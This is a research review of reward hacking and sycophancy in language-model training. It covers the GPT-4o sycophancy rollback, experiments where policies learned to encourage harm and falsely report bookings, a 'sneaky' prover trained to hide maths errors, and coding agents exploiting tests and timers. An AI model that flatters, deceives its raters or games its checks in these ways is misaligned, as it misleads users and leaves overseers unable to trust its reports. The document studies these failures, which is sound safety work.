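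An invented example shows how separate tests can miss such an effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.5 points more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.3, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the initial odds of the honest reply over the flattering one by e³ (about 20) after any single change, but by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after all three.

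OpenAI did not publish a training run without the new signal, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. The company wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had used such a reward, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. But OpenAI's first post described thumbs feedback as an established part of how it taught its models, so the change may have been to use that feedback as a separate reward.

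### Why the update passed its checks

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, ran safety evaluations and had experts try it out. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups. The results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

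Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite these impressions, OpenAI released the update, which had good metrics, because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

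The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between pairs of responses, and how much they used the product. If people like flattery, a policy that learned to flatter by training on their approval will also do well with new users. Such a test can show whether a policy pleases people outside the training data, but not whether pleasing them was the right goal. The expert testers compared the model with a separate standard, OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave.

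Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. It also said it would revise how it used feedback to emphasize long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

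### When the rater is the person being influenced

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job to start a doubtful business. A flattering reply may convince the user that the plan is sound and get a thumbs-up. Good advice about a sound plan would get the same feedback, so the developer sees a satisfied user in both cases, and training makes both kinds of reply more likely. In the earlier notation, h − q is the gap between the score a rater would give and the true quality. Here the response itself can widen that gap by persuading the user, and the policy earns more reward when it does.

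Waiting longer before asking for feedback would catch only some of these errors. A user who is told that a flight is booked will be pleased until they learn that the airline has no record of it, so a later rating would expose the lie, but some false beliefs last. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had validated, and had acted on them by ending relationships, relocating or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so a survey of long-term satisfaction might well have counted them as satisfied.

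Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This is a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating, but it suggests that rewarding user approval would not discourage such replies and might encourage them.

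Paid annotators can also be misled, as the disputed human study showed, but developers have more control over them. They can write instructions, have several people rate the same answer, include answers whose quality they already know, and replace anyone who rates carelessly. Annotators also rarely have a personal stake in whether the business plan is good. And the policy usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal information that it could use.

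Annotators have a drawback too. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, which may not reflect what users care about. A model trained only on their judgements could satisfy the guidelines but frustrate users.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of human choices between responses. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

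| Dataset and raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | High-stakes claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors voting on answers to their own prompts | +8.6 | +23.4 | +16.3 |
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 | +3.4 | +2.9 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

The crowdworkers had the strongest overall preference for agreement, so annotators were not always stricter than users. But many of the users' claims were valid, and agreeing with those is appropriate. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena visitors favoured agreement far more than either group of recruited raters. The three datasets contain different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the difference. Showing the same pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to annotators would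 settle this.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues trained policies on feedback from language models playing the part of users. Their main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the policy on these labels with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

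In the first of four settings, a therapy chatbot talked to users who wanted to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful. In the second, a booking assistant used a tool that always failed, with an error the user couldn't see. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, users with strong views asked political questions.

At first the researchers made every user "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win the user's approval. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

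The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Each user came with a short profile, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why a small share may be enough. Let p be the probability, given what the policy can see, that a user is gameable. If a harmful reply gains G points of reward from a gameable user and loses L from anyone else, it pays off on average when

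p · G > (1 − p) · L

If G and L are equal, p must exceed 50%. A clue can raise p from 2% to above 50% only if it is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A profile that calls the user gullible easily meets this condition, since the researchers gave such profiles only to gameable users.

In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues made it less obvious which users were gameable. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the policy learned to use red as the sign of a gameable user, and learned faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When both groups started with identical messages, the policy had to work out during the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

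Half the users were gameable in these follow-up experiments. If only 2% had been gameable and the policy had made the same mistakes, about 93% of its harmful replies would have gone to users who disliked them, so training would probably have made it more cautious. The result with 2% gameable users therefore depends on clear information about each user. Deployed assistants sometimes have this information because they store profiles and past conversations.

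### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the policy's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The tests were poor at detecting the behaviour anyway. Policies trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and with 2% gameable users the difference disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the particular users the policy has learned to exploit.

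They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

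In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it might ask whether someone wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who changed their minds never found out that the booking tool call had failed. The filter could see the failed call, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, yet it often let these replies through. These replies are harder for a human reader to recognize as exploits because asking about the weather can be sensible advice.

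The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but they don't measure how many there are. The researchers chose how the simulated users would react, and they acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails and a setting where harmful actions lead to higher ratings are both unrealistic. Unlike OpenAI's models, their policies also received no separate reward for accuracy or safety.

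### Training on real users' reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta used the reactions of real users. People using Meta's AI chatbot can mark a response with a heart, which they do for about one response in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, and optimized a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on hearts increased the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased it by 28%.

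The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the model began ending its responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when ending a friendly conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate farewells with approval. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary reward.

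Helpfulness and safety scores both fell relative to the model trained without hearts, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight, although Han and colleagues summarize the results as a gain in approval that maintained both. These effects are much milder than those with simulated users, perhaps because training also used other rewards and a KL penalty. A change in average tone wouldn't show whether the model treated a few vulnerable users differently.

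### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

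These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself, and a model trained on a sycophancy score could learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that this approach may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice, though it accepts that less blatant sycophancy was a short-term improvement. OpenAI also lost some goodwill over the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the strong bonds users had formed with earlier models.

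In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, and introduces a test for emotional reliance, which was not part of the launch process in April.

Outside comparisons show that models still differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, and the models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile instead had little effect. OpenAI had found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence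 of a broad increase. The study's rates don't apply to ordinary use, because its messages were deliberately difficult and its profiles were synthetic.

Removing users' approval from the reward would not eliminate sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the verdicts of a language-model judge. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge's instructions emphasized qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, and 36.9% of the time when they emphasized the opposite qualities. One set of instructions for social harmony had the judge reward responses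 that avoided correcting users' factual errors.

Changing a model's instructions, as OpenAI did the night before the rollback, is an unreliable way to reduce sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. When the models were told to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell to almost zero across the six models tested, and they still responded to real evidence.

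There is little independent evidence on whether deployed chatbots as a whole have improved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that people outside the companies know little about how the chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that studies define sycophancy differently and seldom ask people whether they find a response sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. They could not determine whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

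## Do more capable policies produce more misleading exploits?

Chatbots differ in training as well as capability, so comparing their sycophancy doesn't isolate the effect of capability. To isolate it, researchers could train policies of several sizes against the same reward model and have people judge the wrong answers that scored well. None of the experiments below does all of this. Together they suggest that stronger models rely less on crude exploits such as padding, and that they can write wrong answers that are hard to catch. It is still unclear whether ordinary training makes stronger models write such answers more often.

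### Two policy sizes in 2022

Gao and colleagues included a small test of policy size in their work on overoptimization, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained one policy with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

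The larger policy started out better and gained less. On the fitted curve for RL, d(a − b·log d), gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it has risen by b·d. Two policies that peak at the same d have the same ratio a/b, so the one that gains less must have a smaller a and b, which makes its curve a flatter version of the other.

Even when two policies have the same gap between proxy and gold gains, error can make up more of the larger policy's proxy gain. Suppose the smaller policy gains 1.6 points of proxy reward and 1.0 of gold reward, while the larger one gains 1.1 and 0.5. The gap is 0.6 in both cases, but it is 38% of the smaller policy's proxy gain and 55% of the larger one's.

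Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation that treats RL with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. In this view, a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

The study tested only two policy sizes, and its set-up couldn't detect misleading answers. The paper also suggests that the trends might change abruptly when policies become able to manipulate a reward model, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger policies.

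### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extended these curves to include the amount of preference data. In their model, every possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The developer has M labeled comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K nats. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

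σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term limits how far the policy can shift towards rare, excellent responses. The other term comes from the data, because the labels contain information only about the responses that were compared. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2·log n) above the mean.

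With σ = 1 and p = 1, the data limit is 3.8 points for 600 comparisons and 5.2 points for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only a little over a third.

The researchers recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), because a larger one risks overoptimization and is unlikely to bring further gain. To double that budget, a developer has to square pM. If p = 1, a budget of 12.6 nats takes about 300,000 comparisons, and 25.2 nats would take about 90 billion.

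Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for √(log M).

This law doesn't extend the 2022 result to stronger policies. All the responses came from one fixed policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the formula has no separate term for capability. Capability could affect σ, since a stronger policy's answers may vary less in quality. That would fit the smaller gain of the 6-billion-parameter policy in 2022. The formula also limits only how much gold reward can rise, so a policy that found responses the reward model badly overrates could lose more than the formula allows it to gain.

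### Smaller models and length

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared three policy sizes and found a clear effect. They studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods rearrange the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty to give

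r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The policy's own probabilities thus imply a reward for every response, and training adjusts the policy until the implied rewards reproduce the labelers' choices.

The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. The smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the others and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest was less prone to this and hardly overoptimized under one of the three training objectives. However, when the penalty was weak, even the largest model performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

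Smaller models also relied more on length, which explained more of the variation in their implied rewards. The researchers hypothesize that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from the simplest features in the data. A tight KL budget had a similar effect at every model size. Correcting for length didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from overoptimizing, so it must have been exploiting other features too.

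These results don't show what a stronger policy does to a fixed evaluator, because in DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were more robust when the policy stayed the same size, so the larger reward model might explain the whole improvement. The results also don't show whether the larger models' remaining errors were subtler, because length was the only feature the researchers measured this way.

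### Provers trained to hide mistakes

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment that deliberately produced subtle errors. The researchers trained a large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether the solutions were correct. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining had used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. The researchers wanted to make correct solutions easier to check, and the verifier needed to learn from wrong solutions that looked convincing.

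The researchers call a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: the prover always writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

Soundness becomes harder to achieve as the family of models the verifier faces grows, so a verifier that is sound against weak models may fail against strong ones. In practice, the researchers could test soundness against only a few kinds of attack.

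At the start of each training round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover with PPO, telling it at random to be either helpful or "sneaky". When a solution scored above the batch average, the prover gained the difference if the solution fitted its role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and lost the difference otherwise. The prover lost one point for any solution that didn't beat the average.

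Each new verifier had thus been trained on the solutions that fooled the previous ones. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored as high as correct ones, and its mistakes became less obvious. One early solution answers a question about lemonade sales with remarks about fate and the seller's relatives. A later one is for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it arrives at four gallons instead of three, and $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

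Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge solutions under time pressure. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution and made almost 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell over the rounds but stayed fairly high. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the drop, or practice could have hidden a larger drop. The researchers describe these data as potentially flawed.

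Even a solid result would show only that a strong model can hide mistakes when told to. The sneaky prover was told to include a subtle flaw, warned that it would get negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious, and trained with a reward that favoured wrong answers. The policies that Wen and colleagues trained were given no such instruction.

Two other runs come closer to ordinary training. In one, the prover was not asked for wrong answers or given any other role, and its only reward was the verifier's score, as in RLHF. Optimizing against this score eventually pushed the prover's accuracy below 20%, and the researchers then ended the round and trained a new verifier. The pilot contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three such rounds. There is therefore no sign that the prover's errors became harder for people to catch, although this result shares the pilot's flaws.

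In the other run, the reward depended only on correctness. The prover became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimized ones. People can lose the ability to check a strong model's work even when nothing rewards the model for misleading them.

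The helpful prover stayed readable but achieved only about half the improvement in accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes separating accuracy from readability by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check.

The kind of exploit the prover found depended on the verifier's strength. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, the prover wrote degenerate text. One answer to a question about a father's age repeats phrases like "Let us introduce some useful notations" and ends with a sum in dollars. Against the stronger verifier in the main runs, nonsense worked at first, but the prover later switched to subtle errors. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every sneaky attack tried after the initial round, within the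 limit of 8,000 training steps.

This suggests that a policy capable of writing subtle exploits turns to them when its evaluator learns to reject crude ones. Even a strong policy may produce nonsense if its evaluator is very weak. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they also tuned their settings for only one verifier size. They varied the verifier but kept the prover the same size, so the experiment can't show how a stronger prover would exploit the same verifier.

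### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy close to an initial policy that learned largely by imitating people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection can fail for very capable agents.

An imitator is never certain what people would do. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The imitator is still an excellent model, since the KL divergence from people's behaviour to its predictions is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. For a policy that always takes the action, the KL divergence from the policy to the imitator is only log 1000, or 6.9 nats, while the divergence from the policy to people's behaviour is infinite.

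An imitator is most uncertain in situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every program that could explain human behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For any program that has predicted people well so far, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event E happens, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. If E has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well.

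If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. An agent can therefore switch to the high-reward behaviour after E for a total penalty of at most Δ·log 2 nats, however long it continues. For 30 extra bits, that is about 21 nats. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.) The extra length depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. More training data hardly helps, because there is nearly always still some simple event that has never happened.

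Capability matters because the agent has to find the high-reward behaviour and recognize when it can switch to it. A penalty could appear to work on weak agents but fail on strong ones. The theorem would apply to an agent that earned its reward by misleading an evaluator, but it doesn't imply that misleading is more likely than any other behaviour that scores highly.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a small experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a policy built on the same model played the teacher. The teacher's reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The researchers capped the policy's total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

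With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then sent empty replies too. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few exchanges, after which the base model itself predicted more empty messages. With 10 nats, the teacher produced this silence only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the base model's conversations above those of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time and above those of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time.

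A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing in even one conversation out of 22,000, so the policy had probably moved further from people than from the base model, which imitates them. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per token is little reassurance.

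Silence is easy to notice, so this exploit isn't misleading. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic, and that the base model and the RL were too weak to test the theory directly. The experiment didn't confirm that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple, which is one step in their argument. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

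As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible explanation of the human data. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. They have no practical way to build one yet.

### Evidence from newer models

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from coding and tool use, where the evaluator is a set of tests or a scoring program instead of a learned reward model. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' programs on visible and hidden tests. Models with higher MMLU scores had a smaller gap between the two results, but even the strongest still had one. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, so a developer who saw only those results could not have told sound programs from brittle ones.

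*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports an effect in the opposite direction. In its coding environment, models visibly exploited the evaluator only once they could predict what it would accept, and both abilities appeared only above a certain scale. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen the ability to predict the evaluator, while safety behaviour could partly suppress the exploits.

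The two findings are compatible. A model may need some capability before it can deliberately exploit an evaluator, but a more capable model may solve more tasks honestly and have less to gain from exploits. If so, exploits would first become more common as models improved and then less common. The remaining exploits would come from models that understood their evaluators well, but neither work tested whether those exploits are harder for people to notice.

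Training may matter as much as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests models on multi-step tasks with tools and compares sibling models to estimate the effect of RL. A review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, its RL-tuned variant, on a tool-use benchmark. The review presents this as suggestive evidence from one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

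METR, which evaluates frontier models, had reported similar behaviour in earlier models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cases that *EvalSafetyGap* lists include exploiting visible tests, using cached answers and manipulating an evaluation's timer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites a further METR report on OpenAI's o3. These cases provide little evidence about whether stronger models write answers that mislead people, because the models exploited the scoring of a task rather than a learned reward model, and METR noticed what they had done.

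## Which kind of exploit matters more for safety

Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover that switched from nonsense to subtle errors once its verifier had learned to reject nonsense. A developer with limited time for checking has to decide whether to guard against nonsense or subtle errors first. Researchers disagree about this, and much of their disagreement is over who, if anyone, reads the responses.

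### Approved errors become training data

If a policy starts writing gibberish that the reward model scores highly, anyone who looks at a few samples will notice. The developer can then stop the run, strengthen the KL penalty, or label the gibberish as rejected and retrain the reward model. This labeling may not need people, since Bukharin and colleagues generated their labels automatically. When the policy writes a misleading answer instead, the labeler approves it, the approval goes into the next batch of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score such answers higher.

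Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a similar distinction in a 2023 forum discussion. He argued that RLHF with a steady supply of human labels doesn't need a reward model that can withstand attack. It does need human labelers whom the policy can't fool, but he called that a pretty different problem. He expected errors made only by the reward model, and not by people, to be benign. He also expected them to appear early, because even a simple policy could exploit them, which would give companies a commercial reason to fix them.

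Repeated labeling also changes which exploits are left. Say a policy has 900 obvious exploits and 100 misleading ones, and that in each round labelers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 30% of the misleading ones. If retraining removes whatever they catch, the numbers develop like this:

| | Obvious | Misleading | Misleading share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before labeling | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After one round | 45 | 70 | 61% |
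| After two rounds | 2 | 49 | 96% |

The total falls by about 95%, a real improvement, but nearly all the exploits that remain are the kind labelers miss. The invented figures also overstate how well the process works, because they assume an approved exploit only survives, when each approval is also a label in its favour.

Among natural-looking exploits, the argument applies only to misleading answers. A padded answer looks natural but wastes only a minute of the reader's time. Flattery can do more damage, and the GPT-4o update showed that it can get through both training and testing because users approve of it. Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces answers that convince people of something false. Chandna and colleagues' repaired run weakened the best-known evidence of this in question answering, but the programming result still stands, with some doubts.

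### Learning what the rater would believe

Better labeling may not be enough to solve the problem of misled labelers. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, a vault holds a diamond, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. To forecast well, it has to keep track of what is happening inside the vault. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor's internal state could contain the information that the diamond is gone, while the video it forecasts would look normal.

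The developers want to know whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. They train it on cases that people have labeled. Two very different reporters would fit these labels. The direct translator answers according to what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would reach. Both give the same answer whenever people are right, so correct labels can't distinguish them. They differ when the video is misleading, which is when the developers need the reporter.

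Labels from misled people make the problem worse because they favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose each reporter gives 95% probability to its own answer. When a thief fools the labeler, the simulator gives the resulting label a probability of 95% and the translator gives it 5%, so the label favours the simulator by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats. If labelers are fooled 1% of the time, 10,000 labels favour the simulator by 294 nats and 100,000 labels by 2,944. Collecting more labels from the same people therefore adds evidence for the wrong reporter.

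A reward model can likewise estimate either how good a response is or what a labeler would think of it. Experts with plenty of time would make fewer mistakes than hurried contractors, so a reward model that imitated the experts would be wrong less often. But a policy could still exploit whatever fools the experts.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any plausible way a proposed training method could fail, and treat the problem as unsolved if they find one. They don't claim that training will usually produce a human simulator. In practice, it might produce a direct translator instead, because simulating a person takes a lot of extra computation. For this reason, they consider rewarding simpler or faster reporters. Their counterexample is a predictor whose internal description of the world is so unlike a person's that translating it is harder than simulating the person.

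The problem also arises only if the network contains the right answer. The question-answering policies in Wen and colleagues' study had seen only a tenth of each story, so they often had no hidden knowledge to elicit. Such policies need to be given the missing information.

### Helper models that a policy can exploit

The argument for also worrying about incoherent exploits comes largely from FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), its co-founder Adam Gleave observes that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use other AI systems to help train or check it. A reward model is one such helper. If the main system can exploit its helpers, the plan fails, even if the helpers are accurate on ordinary inputs.

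Gleave rates five approaches by how able the main system is to exploit its helper and how strong its incentive is to do so:

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
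| Amplification, where an imitator consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as tests and inspection of a network's internals | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are his subjective judgements. The incentive is high in the first two rows because the helper supplies the training signal, so training favours whatever raises the helper's rating. An imitator is trained to match human behaviour and gains little by fooling anyone, though its performance is also limited to about the human level. In amplification, each copy has information about the others' weaknesses, but the system would only hurt its own performance by asking itself questions that exploit them. Auditing tools don't supply a training signal directly, but some pressure to fool them remains because developers may use an audit to decide whether to abort a run or change its settings, and then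 try again until the audit looks good.

Gleave argues that scalable oversight protects people from being tricked, but not if a response fools both the person and the AI assisting them. He also warns that a policy may exploit a reward model faster than people can supply corrections.

His evidence that helpers will be exploitable comes partly from the game of Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The adversary was trained with 8% of the computing power used to train a superhuman version of KataGo, and it won 94 of 100 games against that version. It won by getting KataGo to build a large circular group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. Such positions are rare in games between people, but an amateur can learn the trick and use it without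 a computer.

After the researchers patched a first, cruder weakness, the adversary stopped making progress and they considered cancelling the run. They left it going because some processors were idle, and Gleave recalls that its win rate suddenly rose a few days later. Finding no exploit in a reward model after a week of searching is therefore also limited reassurance.

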